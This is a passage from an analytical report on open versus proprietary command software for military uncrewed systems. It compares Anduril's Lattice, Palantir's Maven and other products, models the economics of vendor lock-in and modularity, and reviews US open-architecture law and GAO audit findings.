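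Lattice runs on many computers, called nodes, which might be on the frigate, the patrol aircraft and the helicopter. Maker B's boat publishes its track to the nearest node, and the network passes it to the others. According to an older edition of Anduril's *Entities overview*, the nodes' pictures "eventually" become consistent, and administrators can filter what each node receives. Two officers may therefore see different maps for a while, or permanently if an administrator filters their nodes differently.

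Operators can also override some of the data. An officer on the patrol aircraft might mark the contact as hostile, and the new label would spread to the other nodes even though Maker B's radar produced the track. This is useful when the officer is right, but if the officer has mistaken a fishing boat for the minelayer, the mistake also reaches the frigate. The commander therefore needs to see who changed the label and on what evidence.

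Anduril's *Principles* advises developers to assume that the network will sometimes fail and to keep essential processing on the local device. This suits a force that expects jamming, but only tests can show how well a particular installation works when the network fails.

### What outsiders can reach, and on what terms

Outside developers can send data to Anduril's Lattice and retrieve data from it through three APIs, for entities, tasks and stored files. In *Building with Lattice*, Anduril invites them to build operator displays, connections to hardware, and services that process data already in the system, such as track correlation, which determines whether two detections are of the same object. Outsiders can therefore contribute to some of the system's central functions as well as connect platforms to it.

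Anyone can download the Python version of the Lattice software development kit (SDK), the package of code through which a program uses the APIs. According to Anduril's *Lattice Sandboxes*, developers whom the company accepts into its programme also get free test environments with simulated data, two at a time and for up to 12 hours each. Applications built there can move to other Lattice installations.

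The terms of use give Anduril much more power than they give the developer. Under the SDK licence dated April 2025, Anduril alone decides whether a product is compatible with Lattice. It can change the SDK without notice, and a new version may not work with older applications. It can also end the licence if it decides that supplying the SDK is no longer commercially viable, and the developer must then stop using the SDK and the related APIs. If that happened and Maker B had no other contract with Anduril, its boats could lose their authorised connection to the frigate.

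Developers own the applications they write. They may not use the Lattice SDK to write applications for other platforms, but they may connect to those platforms by other means. This rule could be read as either allowing or prohibiting a gateway that links Lattice to a rival's orchestration software, so a navy that needs one should get written permission.

These are the standard terms for developers, and a government may have negotiated better ones. Under the standard terms, Lattice does not meet the US Navy's strict test for an open interface, because outsiders can read the interface but have no consensus process for shaping it, and Anduril, which sells the product, also judges conformance. Anduril's *The Lattice API* warns that interfaces marked as beta can change without notice and may not exist on every installation.

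The documentation also shows that an overseer could use the API to inspect the source of each entity, the author of each task, and the task's status and errors. But according to the older edition of Anduril's documentation, Entity Manager, the service behind the shared map, supplies no historical data. To reconstruct a mistaken strike, a navy would need a recorder that subscribes to the live stream and saves it. Like a recorder on NATO's data link interface, it would preserve a decision's inputs and outputs, but not the software's reasoning unless Anduril published it.

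### Maven and Foundry: open data, company software

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort begun in 2017 to find objects in surveillance footage automatically. The current system combines drone video, satellite images, troop records and supply data on one map. A user can turn a detection into a target, compare ways of attacking it and pass on the chosen one. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) lists the system's main components, including Foundry (Palantir's general data platform) and a tool called Target Workbench.

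Foundry organises data around what Palantir calls an ontology, a model of real things, such as ships, units and depots, and how they relate. Palantir recommends giving each type of object several small sets of capabilities, similar to Anduril's bag of components. Developers select the parts of the ontology they need, and Foundry generates a code library for those parts in a common programming language. They can also use a published web API, described in Palantir's *Introduction*.

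Palantir's public commitment to open data is stronger than Anduril's. Palantir states that its platforms keep data in its original format, make it available through standard interfaces and, by default, also offer processed data in open formats. A navy should therefore be able to move its ship positions and sensor reports to another supplier. The links between objects, the access rules and the steps by which staff turn a detection into a target would be harder to move, and rebuilding them could take much longer than copying the data.

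Public statements differ on who owns Maven. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, calling it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product". But *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official message describing it as government-owned and contractor-operated commercial software, with data and interfaces that belong to the Defense Department. Both descriptions could be true if the government owns its installation and data but only licenses the underlying code. The public statements don't settle the question, and the answer determines whether another contractor could take over running the system.

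The operator's role in targeting also depends on how a force sets Maven up. Parts of the process can be automated so that a person approves a target and the software connects the sensor to the weapon, according to Rozouvan's *Special Report*, a Janes article based on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. This keeps a person in the loop, but the approval is then the last chance to catch an error. How well the person can judge the target depends on what Maven displays at that moment, including any doubt about the identification.

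Other governments are buying Maven. Adamowski (2026), in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, reported a Polish contract in November 2026. NATO also uses a version, and a NATO official told Janes that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not formally test it alongside other systems. A common product can make it easier for allies to share data, but it does not show that they could share data as easily with an ally that had bought a different product.

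### Hivemind, Auterion and SitaWare

Hivemind is the clearest example of proprietary software with an open interface. Shield AI keeps the code private but sells tools that let customers develop their own behaviours. In the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, Hivemind flies on a jet built by Anduril, which makes competing autonomy software. Anduril had to accept this because the Air Force required A-GRA. The same company can therefore be much more or less open depending on whether its customer insists on openness.

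Auterion builds on PX4, the open-source autopilot, and uses MAVLink. If the company failed, a navy with capable engineers could maintain the PX4 code itself or hire someone else to do it. Auterion's own additions, such as its software for coordinating groups of drones, are commercial products, and PX4's open licence gives a buyer no right to their source code.

SitaWare, made by the Danish company Systematic, is closer to traditional command software. It exchanges unit positions, map overlays and orders in NATO and other multinational formats, which matters because Systematic's customers have to work with allies. Users can export the shared picture in these formats, but not necessarily a staff's plans, settings and working history. Systematic also offers development kits for adding functions.

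The table compares the five products. A question mark means that the buyer would have to look in the contract.

| | Lattice | Maven and Foundry | Hivemind | Auterion | SitaWare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published interfaces | APIs for entities, tasks and files | Web API and kits for using the ontology | A-GRA on the Air Force's jets | MAVLink and PX4's interfaces | NATO and multinational formats |
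| Portable data | Live data through the API; full history? | Stored and processed data in open formats; workflows? | ? | PX4 flight logs; data from other products? | Data that the exchange formats cover; the rest? |
| Source access | Client libraries only | None offered publicly | None offered publicly | PX4 is open; company additions are not | None offered publicly |
| Who approves extensions | Anduril, under its standard licence | ? | ? | Nobody for private changes to PX4; company products? | ? |
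| Who can update it or switch it off | Anduril can change or withdraw the SDK; installed copies? | Palantir supplies it as a service; shut-off rights? | ? | The buyer can maintain PX4; company products? | ? |
| What operators and auditors can inspect | Sources, task authors, status and errors; internal reasoning? | Map, data and workflow steps; how it ranks options? | Data that crosses the A-GRA boundary; internal reasoning? | PX4 code and logs; company additions? | Shared map and messages; internal processing? |

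Questions about updates or shut-off remain unanswered for all five products. A developer can decide whether to connect a boat without those answers, but a navy needs them because it may have to use the system in combat over twenty years.

### What the American agreements commit the buyer to

In March 2026 the Army merged more than 120 purchasing arrangements for Anduril's products into one contract. It lasts five years, and the Army can extend it for another five. The U.S. Army (2026) describes the contract's $20 billion value as a maximum, not a spending commitment. An Anduril official called the agreement an "ordering guide", according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Says New $20 Billion Army Enterprise Deal Is An ‘Ordering Guide’*. The first order, for Lattice as the command software for defences against drones, was worth $87.7 million, less than 0.5 per cent of the maximum.

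The Army expects its contract with Anduril to save money through prices agreed in advance, discounts that grow with annual spending, and an end to the fees that other contractors added when they resold Anduril's products. It also promises that the contract will not replace competition on future programmes. But the discounts make further purchases from Anduril more attractive, and an officer who needs something quickly can order it from the company without negotiating a new contract. In June the Army used the contract to buy the common data layer for its new command system. It had tried a rival design from a team led by Lockheed Martin in another division, so it had an alternative to compare. Breaking Defense reported that Lockheed would continue to lead that division's system.

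The Army's announcement covers prices and ordering. It does not mention data rights, source code, advance notice of interface changes, or what would happen if Anduril withdrew a product. Individual orders may cover these points, which matter more to the Army's future freedom of choice than the $20 billion figure.

Palantir has a similar agreement with the Army. It replaces 75 contracts and is worth up to $10 billion over ten years, according to Nextgov's *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement* (2026). Maven began under a separate contract, whose ceiling the Pentagon set at $480 million in 2024 and raised to nearly $1.3 billion a year later.

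On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. His memo also moved Maven's administration to the office of the Pentagon's AI chief and its contracts to Palantir's Army agreement. The funding and the change of management were a larger step than the label, which was already in use. Palantir stated in 2024 that Project Maven had become a programme of record after moving to an intelligence agency in 2023, and the Marine Corps called Maven a joint programme of record in 2025.

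A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) saw a risk that Palantir might make Maven the platform on which all other command systems depend. "That would lock them in for a decade," the official said. The official still broadly supported Feinberg's proposals because they would give the effort priority and make someone answerable for it.

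### The case for letting one company integrate

Suppose Maker B's contact appears in the wrong place on the frigate's map. If the system came from many suppliers, Maker B may blame the gateway, the gateway's owner may blame the display, and the navy has to find the fault itself. If one company supplied the whole chain, the navy can demand a repair from that company, whose engineers can see both sides of every interface and can't blame another supplier. For a navy with few software engineers, this may be the best argument for an integrated system.

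The company can also change both sides of an interface at once. If its engineers find that operators need a new warning, they can add it to the aircraft's software, the data model and the screen in one release. With a shared standard, they would have to persuade other members to adopt the change, or add a private extension and accept the incompatibility. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that Maven grew so fast because it had very little structure, and that making it a programme of record earlier would have slowed it.

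Users seem to want Maven. Stanley has said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. War with Iran and orders from above account for some of that growth. User numbers don't measure the accuracy of Maven's advice, and DefenseScoop describes a process cut from hours to minutes or less without citing a published test.

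Tuning is another advantage of company-owned platforms, but some of the gains companies cite do not require a closed system. Anduril states that the binary encoding it uses between nodes needs 30 to 50 per cent less bandwidth than JSON, a common text format, which would help on a jammed link. The encoding, Protocol Buffers, is freely available, and a government could require it in an open architecture. Skydio's argument for linking a small aircraft's cameras directly to its planner is a stronger case for designing components together.

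Private investment can also get a product to the field before a government has finished writing requirements. The company can then reuse what it has developed, as Anduril did when it applied the approach from its surveillance towers to its later products. Maven, by contrast, was developed in part by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, together with industry, according to the U.S. Marine Corps. A government buyer has a better claim to rights in a product when public money paid for some of the work.

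### What a public API can leave closed

Critics of these platforms can still object that a public API gives outsiders access on the company's terms. Maker B can send tracks to Lattice and build a new display for it, but a navy might not be able to replace Anduril's central services with a rival's and keep the rest running. Anyone can read the data model, but Anduril decides what the next version will contain. Under its standard licence, developers may not reverse engineer the SDK or use it to create a competing one.

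Suppose Lattice merges radar tracks from two boats into a single contact, and the commander approves a strike on what looks like one vessel. An auditor with access to the API could compare the original tracks with the merged one and see that something went wrong. To find out why, the auditor would need the matching rules, the settings in force that day and the software version. A company can supply all three without publishing its source code, but the contract has to require it.

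A supplier that integrates the system is also accountable only for the parts it accepts responsibility for. Under the SDK licence, Anduril takes no responsibility for other companies' applications and offers the SDK without warranty. If the frigate's system combines Maker B's integration, a third company's display and Anduril's central services, the navy may face the dispute over blame that it paid to avoid. It needs a separate contract that makes Anduril responsible for the combined system.

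A supplier could also cut off a buyer in different ways. Anduril's right to withdraw the SDK does not show that it can disable software already running on the frigate. A remote switch may matter little for Maven, because a contractor operates it and the service would probably deteriorate if the contractor's staff stopped maintaining it. A buyer worried about either case would want a copy it can run on its own computers, people trained to run it, and the right to keep using the last working version.

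A navy can test much of this before it signs a contract. It could ask the company to export one day's tracks, tasks and operator actions from an exercise, then pay a rival to rebuild the frigate's tactical picture from that export. Any gaps in the rival's version would show what the navy stood to lose by switching suppliers.

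## The economics of lock-in and interchangeable parts

A navy's switching cost is whatever it would have to buy, build or learn again after changing suppliers. Economists have studied such costs in banking, software and photocopier repair, and much of their reasoning also applies to command systems. That reasoning often favours open interfaces, though less automatically than supporters of open architecture tend to assume.

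### What an incumbent can charge

In an invented example, replacing the frigate's orchestration software would cost the navy $60 million, and the next contract runs for five years. A rival offers equally good software for $40 million a year. If the incumbent charges $50 million a year, staying costs the navy $50 million more over the contract, which is less than the $60 million cost of switching. Switching saves money only if the incumbent charges more than $52 million a year. With a switching cost of S and a contract of T years, an incumbent can charge up to about S/T a year more than an equally good rival, or $12 million here. If the rival's software were worth $5 million a year more to the navy, the incumbent could charge only $7 million extra.

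Lock-in doesn't necessarily make the system more expensive over its lifetime. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer 2006) begins with a model in which two identical companies compete for one customer over two periods. In the second period, the winner charges just under its rival's cost plus the customer's switching cost. Both companies foresee this, so each bids below cost for the first contract by the amount of the switching cost. In the navy's case, the supplier would give a $60 million discount on the first contract and recover it on the second. If procurement worked like this, hard bargaining at the start would protect the navy's budget without an open interface.

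An early discount may not make up for the higher prices that follow. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, calls this pattern "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing and gives the example of a cheap printer with expensive ink. Buyers choose too elaborate a printer and then print too little. Similarly, a navy could get its orchestration software cheaply and then face such high charges for connecting new platforms that it leaves useful boats unconnected. Companies may also spend the profits they expect to make later on marketing instead of discounts, and the official who accepts an early discount may have changed jobs long before prices rise.

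Farrell and Klemperer conclude that companies probably choose incompatibility too often, and favour a "thoughtfully pro-compatibility" public policy. The closest evidence they cite to a military purchase is Greenstein's 1993 study of mainframe computers bought by US federal agencies in the 1970s. Agencies tended to return to their existing supplier, even after Greenstein allowed for other reasons the agency and supplier might suit each other. This is good evidence that incumbents have an advantage, but it does not show that agencies overpaid across the original and repeat contracts combined.

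### Counting adaptors

A common interface reduces one part of the switching cost, the cost of connecting software. Suppose an alliance has 5 control systems and 20 types of platform, and wants every system to work with every type. If each pair needs its own adaptor, engineers have to write 5 × 20 = 100 adaptors. With a common interface, each system and each platform type needs only one, for a total of 5 + 20 = 25. In general, a common interface reduces the number of adaptors for m control systems and k platform types from m × k to m + k.

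The saving from a common interface depends heavily on the number of control systems. A navy with one control system and 20 platform types needs 20 adaptors without a common interface and 21 with one, so adopting the standard saves nothing at first. The navy saves money when it replaces the control system, because the new one needs 1 adaptor instead of 20. At $1 million per adaptor, this cuts the switching cost from $60 million to $41 million and the incumbent's maximum premium from $12 million to $8.2 million a year.

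The count also somewhat overstates the standard's advantage. An adaptor for a general interface may cost more than one written for a single pair, and if it costs four times as much, the alliance saves nothing. Incompatible versions of the standard would also require more adaptors. If half the platform types use one version and half another, each control system needs two adaptors, and the total rises from 25 to 30.

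Companies may hesitate to build to an interface that nobody else uses. This is a network effect, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Klemperer warns that agreeing a standard can be "painfully slow" when the participants want different outcomes. A company with a proprietary product has a strong incentive to promote it with low early prices, whereas an open standard may have no owner willing to do so. A defence ministry can promote an open standard by making it a condition of a large order.

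### The option value of modules

An interface also lets the navy replace one part and keep the rest, which is valuable when nobody knows which new designs will work. In *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark put a value on this by treating each module as a financial option, a right that the holder need not use. A navy can try a new tracker and keep the old one if the new one is worse.

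Suppose the navy redesigns its entire command system, and the difference in value between the new system and the old one follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $100 million. Half the time, the new system is worse, so the navy keeps the old one and gains nothing. Averaged over all outcomes, the expected gain is $100 million divided by √(2π), or about $40 million before development costs.

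Now suppose engineers have split the system into four independent modules of equal size, for tracking, planning, communications and display. The variances of independent modules add, so each module has a quarter of the total variance and half the standard deviation, $50 million. The expected gain from redesigning each module is about $20 million, or $80 million for all four. With n modules, each one's standard deviation is 1/√n of the whole system's, so the total gain from all n is √n times as large. The gain grows because the navy can reject a bad display and still keep a good tracker.

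Trying several designs for each module adds more value. The usual measure, which *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* calls Q(k), is the expected value of the best of k designs tried in parallel. In the example, a second design raises the expected gain per module from $20 million to $34 million, and a third raises it to $44 million, so each extra design adds less than the one before.

A modular design may benefit customers more than the company that creates it. IBM designed its System/360 computers in the 1960s so that customers could add disk drives and printers as modules. According to Baldwin and Henkel, new firms, many of them started by former IBM employees, soon began selling competing devices. A supplier aware of this history may not divide its command system into modules unless a customer insists.

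The argument matters more when the technology is improving quickly. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company deciding whether to install an AI system now, run a pilot or wait. The model represents modularity as the share of later AI progress that the installed system can absorb without a costly new installation. If the value of the best available software rises from 100 to 200, a system with a share of 0.2 reaches 120, and one with a share of 0.9 reaches 190. Above a certain share, installing now is the best choice. At a low share, faster progress can make waiting better than installing now. Tewari works at an investment firm, and the model is theoretical rather than based on purchase records, but its logic suits a navy choosing mission autonomy software that might be outdated in two years.

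### What breaks the result

The √n gain assumes that the modules succeed or fail independently. If all four depend on the same jammed radio link, their results will tend to be correlated. When every pair has a correlation of ρ and the system's total risk stays the same, the multiplier becomes √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)). For four modules with a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 2 to about 1.26, and the expected gain falls from $80 million to about $50 million. With perfect correlation, splitting the system adds nothing. *The Valuation of Modular Projects* (Rodrigues and Armada, 2006) reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, unless the modules are cheaper or more valuable than the undivided system.

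They also question how much of the gain is due to modularity. In their model, a large part comes from being able to choose between the undivided system and the set of modules, much as a buyer chooses between two rival systems. A navy could get that part of the gain by funding two complete prototypes.

Modules can also interact. A tracker that reports twice as many contacts may overload a planner that worked well with the old one, so the navy cannot judge the tracker alone. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) gives the example of a component with the effects (2, −1, −1), which helps one goal and harms two others. Someone can describe it as two components, a helpful (2, 0, 0) and a harmful (0, −1, −1), but if the buyer must use both at the same strength, the outcome is unchanged. The same applies to mission software that finds more boats but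 drains the battery and fills the radio link. The navy benefits from splitting this software only if engineers change the design so that it can get the better detection with less battery and radio use.

Dividing a system too finely can be as harmful as not dividing it. In simulations from *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, too much integration slowed adaptation and could lock in an inferior design early. When modules were too small, the design cycled and stopped improving. Similar cycling could occur if one team tuned the tracker to the current planner while another tuned the planner to the previous tracker.

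Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, value a modular design by adding up the option values of its modules and subtracting the cost of creating the architecture. In the navy's example, splitting the system raises the expected gain by $40 million, so the split is not worthwhile if the new interfaces cost more than that. Any loss of performance also reduces the gain. *From Modular to Distributed Open Architectures* (2016) notes that designers of some microelectronics and communication systems have to combine standard modules into an integrated architecture to improve overall performance.

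Testing may be the largest of these costs for an armed system. If the navy has three versions of each of the four modules (the existing one and two new candidates), it can assemble 3⁴ = 81 different systems. The table continues this example with an assumed cost of $1 million per combination tested, and excludes the cost of developing the candidates.

| New candidates per module | Possible combinations | Expected gain | Cost of testing all | Gain after testing |
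|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $80 million | $16 million | $64 million |
| 2 | 81 | $136 million | $81 million | $55 million |
| 3 | 256 | $178 million | $256 million | −$78 million |

A sensible navy would test only some of the 256 combinations. If the modules were independent, it could test each alternative once, which would take 12 tests for four modules with three alternatives each. If faults might arise between two modules, nine well-chosen combinations out of the 81 made up only of alternatives would include every pair of alternatives from different modules. Those nine could still miss a fault that involves three particular modules, such as a tracker, a planner and a radio that work in any pair but overload the processor when all three run. How many combinations the navy can safely skip therefore depends on how well the interfaces isolate the modules, which engineers must also demonstrate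 by testing.

### How lock-in moves

The common interface cut the navy's switching cost from $60 million to $41 million. Apart from the one new adaptor, the remaining cost might consist of $10 million for data, $15 million for certification, $10 million for training and $5 million for replacing the integrator's knowledge. A new interface standard would do little to reduce these four costs.

A navy that changes suppliers may have to pay to recreate data as well as to copy files. Suppose the supplier has spent years labelling sonar recordings from Maker C's underwater vehicles and using them to tune its detection software. If the navy owns the recordings but not the labels, a rival has to repeat the work. Certification evidence is specific to particular software on particular hardware, so a new supplier must produce its own, and will struggle if the incumbent owns the simulator on which the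 navy ran the original tests.

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer pays only when first switching to a supplier, from transaction costs, which it pays at every switch. Training is a learning cost, so a crew that has learned both systems can change between them without retraining, at least until its skills fade. A navy that keeps a few crews proficient on a rival supplier's system has already paid part of the cost of switching to it.

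In an open architecture, the integrator can become the hardest supplier to replace. Its engineers know which gateway drops messages under load and which workaround keeps Maker B's radar tracks in the right place. If they have not written this down, the navy depends on the integrator, which may own none of the modules.

Suppliers sometimes create new switching costs deliberately. Klemperer's examples include Gillette, which repeatedly changed its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. A command software company could leave its published interface unchanged and put every useful new function in private messages. It could also open the modules that matter least and keep the crucial one closed. Interchangeable parts don't guarantee low prices. *The Pricing and Profitability of Modular Clusters* (Clark, Woodard and Baldwin, 2003) argues that a group of companies making complementary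 modules could, in theory, price them much as one big firm would. The navy therefore needs real competition to supply each module, however many modules the system has.

AI coding agents could make adaptors so cheap to write that the navy might be able to afford a hundred of them. That weakens the simple case for a common interface, but the navy would still have to test and maintain all hundred. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites the common estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of software's lifetime cost comes after initial development. Klotz expects organisations to go on buying most mission-critical systems, and points out that those who build their own with AI come to depend on the AI's supplier. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) predicts that checking will become scarcer as code becomes cheaper. It cites a study of 304,362 AI-written changes to public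 software, which introduced 484,606 problems. Most were signs of poor design, not outright errors, and about a quarter remained in the latest version. The study covers ordinary software written with earlier tools, so the rates may not apply to a navy using current ones. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes the arguments so far about customers leaving their suppliers as conditional, not based on observed departures.

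### Three ownership models

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, argue that the military should own the orchestration layer, partly to prevent an allied government from refusing a particular company's product for reasons unrelated to military need. Public ownership would also give the common interface the powerful sponsor that open standards often lack. They want the military to state a simple problem and industry, not officials, to design the software that solves it.

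Linus Terhorst, who wrote the RUSI commentary, doubts that governments have enough engineers to run such a layer. In the example, owning the code removes a supplier's legal power to withhold it, but if only that supplier's engineers understand the code, most of the $60 million switching cost remains. The armed services could also become locked in to a single government office, with no rival to turn to if it is slow to approve a new platform.

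Terhorst's alternative is to allow company ownership but mandate modular standards and regularly hold new competitions. Under Britain's mixed arrangement for combat management systems, companies develop the software, the government keeps the intellectual property, and the incumbent must periodically compete to keep its contract.

Under the switching-cost model, more frequent competition can protect the incumbent if the switching cost stays the same. With a $60 million switching cost, a challenger for a five-year contract must be $12 million a year cheaper than the incumbent. If the navy reopens the contract every two years, the challenger must be $30 million a year cheaper, unless it is willing to bid low in the hope of winning later rounds. For Terhorst's proposal to work, the mandated standards and the contract terms for data and certification must first lower the switching cost. Bondar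 and Mande would still object that a company controls a vital military capability between competitions.

Under the third model, one supplier provides the whole system. Its advocates cite performance and clear responsibility, as Skydio does for its aircraft. According to economic theory, the navy also avoids the cost of creating an architecture and has far fewer combinations to test. Farrell and Klemperer show that switching costs give a supplier no market power if the contract fixes all prices and qualities for the life of the system. A navy choosing this model should therefore negotiate the price of connecting future platforms, exporting its data and handing over to a successor while rival bidders still want the contract. But it cannot foresee everything it will need over twenty years, and the supplier will have the advantage in negotiating anything the contract omits. Terhorst's case for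 common interfaces between makers and allies also counts against this model.

A navy can combine the models. Miraglia (2014), in *Systems Architectures and Innovation*, argues that modular and integrated design can coexist. The navy might buy Maker A's small camera aircraft as a tightly integrated product, let companies compete to supply the mission autonomy for Maker D's larger aircraft, and own the interfaces and recordings itself. Public ownership seems most useful for the interfaces and recordings because they need to outlast any single supplier and benefit less from rapid experimentation.

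### What theory cannot settle

The choice of model depends on quantities that nobody can derive from theory. In the example with one new candidate per module, the modular system has an expected gain of $64 million after testing. If creating the interfaces costs $30 million, the gain falls to $34 million, less than the roughly $39 million from redesigning the undivided system after a single $1 million test. If the interfaces cost $15 million, the modular system's gain is $49 million, which makes it the better choice. Rodrigues and Armada report that the main difficulty in valuing modular software is estimating each module's technical uncertainty, which was assumed in the example.

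Switching costs are also hard to observe. Shum's 1999 estimate for breakfast cereals, which Farrell and Klemperer cite, was $3.43 per switch, more than the price of any of the brands. Shum had to infer it from household purchases because switching cereals involves no separate charge. A navy can measure switching costs more directly by asking every bidder to price the transition separately, then comparing that figure with the actual cost. To tell whether lock-in has raised its total spending, it would also need the prices from the first contract, since a large early discount may have offset the later premium.

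## What audits and programme records show about cost and delay

The frigate example used invented prices, and audits of real programmes contain few figures that could replace them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, spent 19 months reviewing 20 weapons programmes for its report *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025). Fourteen reported using a modular open systems approach (MOSA), building a weapon from separable modules with standard interfaces. None of the 20 could produce a formal analysis of the costs and savings of using MOSA.

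### What American law requires

Two acts of Congress require MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable". The defence act for 2017 covers major programmes that passed either of the first two development approvals after 1 January 2019, and the act for 2021 covers all other acquisition programmes. A major programme is exempt if the official who approves full development determines in writing that MOSA is not practicable.

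The law allows company-designed interfaces. An interface qualifies if it follows a widely supported standard, where a suitable one exists, or if the supplier delivers a description of the interface on terms the law sets. Maker D's private interface could therefore qualify, even though it would fail the Navy guidebook's stricter test.

The 2017 act also gives the government "government purpose rights" in the technical data for an interface that it and a company both paid to develop. The government may then give the data to a rival supplier for government work, but not for commercial use. It gets the same rights if a company developed the interface entirely with its own money and the interface is part of a MOSA, but the Pentagon must then negotiate fair payment. The defence secretary can also decide that negotiating different rights would serve the country better. These rights cover only the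 interface, so the company can keep the code behind it secret.

Turning these rights into contract rules has been slow. Officials began writing the regulations in 2012, under an earlier law, and were still drafting them in October 2024. New statutes kept changing what the regulations had to cover, and the Pentagon and industry agreed to freeze many data-rights rules for three years. Industry groups also objected that the draft would make programmes acquire more rights than they needed.

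### Twenty programmes and no cost-benefit analysis

GAO chose 20 programmes. Nine were major programmes that had become subject to the 2017 act, and eleven were recent additions to the "middle tier", a faster track meant to deliver a prototype or complete fielding within five years. Most are missiles, aircraft or satellites. None is a command system for uncrewed platforms, so the results apply to such systems only indirectly.

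The count of 14 relies on what the programmes reported. Auditors read documents and interviewed officials, but did not check whether the designs were technically modular. The programmes also meant different things by MOSA. The Army's new assault aircraft used cost data from older aircraft to decide how to make upgrades and repairs cheaper. Its new helicopter engine used open interfaces mainly so that the engine would fit aircraft from different builders.

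Many planning documents lacked details that suppliers would need. Only four programmes listed the minimum set of separable components in their requests for bids. The Navy's Constellation frigate programme did not identify the ship's main components in any of the three documents that GAO checked, so bidders could not tell from them which parts the Navy wanted to be able to replace.

Officials who rejected MOSA mostly cited added development cost and time, or doubted that it would bring much benefit. They may have been right in some cases, but nobody did the analysis needed to show it. Much of the saving from modularity should appear in operation and support, which make up about 70 per cent of a weapon's lifetime cost, but Pentagon officials told GAO that they had no agreed method for estimating that saving. They offered as evidence of savings an unvalidated consultant's study for Army aviation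 and an analysis from a graduate programme.

A buyer who doesn't know how often a system will be upgraded can't know whether open interfaces will save money. Suppose open interfaces add $50 million to the cost of developing a radar and then save $15 million at each upgrade. With an upgrade every five years, the savings over twenty years total $60 million. Because later savings are worth less than money spent now, at a discount rate of 3 per cent they are worth only $42 million, which is less than the added cost. With an upgrade every four years, there are five savings, worth $53 million at the same rate, and the investment pays off.

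GAO also asked nine offices that oversee groups of programmes how they looked for parts that several programmes could share. Only two had a formal process for coordinating MOSA.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that 12 of 20 middle-tier programmes were using or planning to use a modular open systems approach (MOSA). GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the figure at 16 of 23, along with 13 of 19 major programmes. These figures do not establish a trend, because the groups contain different programmes and the counts include plans. A Navy hypersonic missile programme that was not using MOSA in the January 2025 audit was among those expecting to meet GAO's standard for it in 2026.

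The average time for a major programme to deliver its first usable capability rose from almost 12 years to more than 12. This is weak evidence against MOSA, since many things delay programmes and most of its benefits should come with later upgrades. But it does not support the idea that openness speeds up the first delivery.

Programmes also reported that the standards kept changing. The Army's engine programme and an Air Force cruise missile programme were already verifying their designs when policies and standards changed. A cargo helicopter programme had trouble following a reference architecture that the Army was still defining. Staffing has also become a problem. Open architecture requires the buyer to do more of the integration itself, but 37 of the 48 programmes that GAO assessed in 2026 had lost staff.

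### Programmes that dropped openness or paid heavily for it

The Air Force originally planned a modular open systems approach (MOSA) for the B-52 bomber's new radar, expecting it to make upgrades easier through 2050 and beyond. It then directed the programme to use an existing radar to save money. Opening up that design would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million, and officials worried that it would cause delay, so they dropped the idea after an informal analysis. The programme still fell ten months behind schedule because of test failures and other problems, though an open design might have made the delay longer.

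A better comparison comes from the Navy and the Air Force, which are adapting the same anti-radar missile. The Navy rejected a modular open systems approach (MOSA) because of cost and schedule, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had prepared a business case. Air Force leaders turned down a plan to only repackage the existing design and paid for a modular one instead. They expect their version to cost more and take longer to develop, but to be much cheaper and quicker to modify. The missiles differ in other ways, but if both services record the cost of each later upgrade, they will have better evidence than most of what exists now.

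Some programmes may have good reason to reject openness. The Space Force planned only two satellites in one weather programme and decided that upgrading them after launch would cost too much. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellite programmes could reuse the components. This is a fair objection if any of those programmes would actually do so.

The costliest example is an older Air Force programme. According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2013), the Air Force planned to fit open-architecture electronics to 519 C-130 transport aircraft for $4 billion. Years of maintenance had left the cockpits so different that the upgrades needed custom-built hardware and software. The estimate rose above $6 billion for only 221 aircraft, raising the average cost per aircraft from about $8 million to more than $27 million. The Air Force moved to end the programme in its 2013 budget. Some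 of the increase came from spreading development costs over fewer aircraft, and the varied cockpits contributed more than the open design did. A navy whose frigates have had different refits should still expect similar problems.

Closed systems can also be expensive to upgrade. The Air Force was spending over $2 billion on the B-2 bomber's communications, networking and defensive equipment without competition, because only the prime contractor had the necessary data and software. GAO did not estimate how much competition would have saved.

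### Uncrewed aircraft and the claims for UCS

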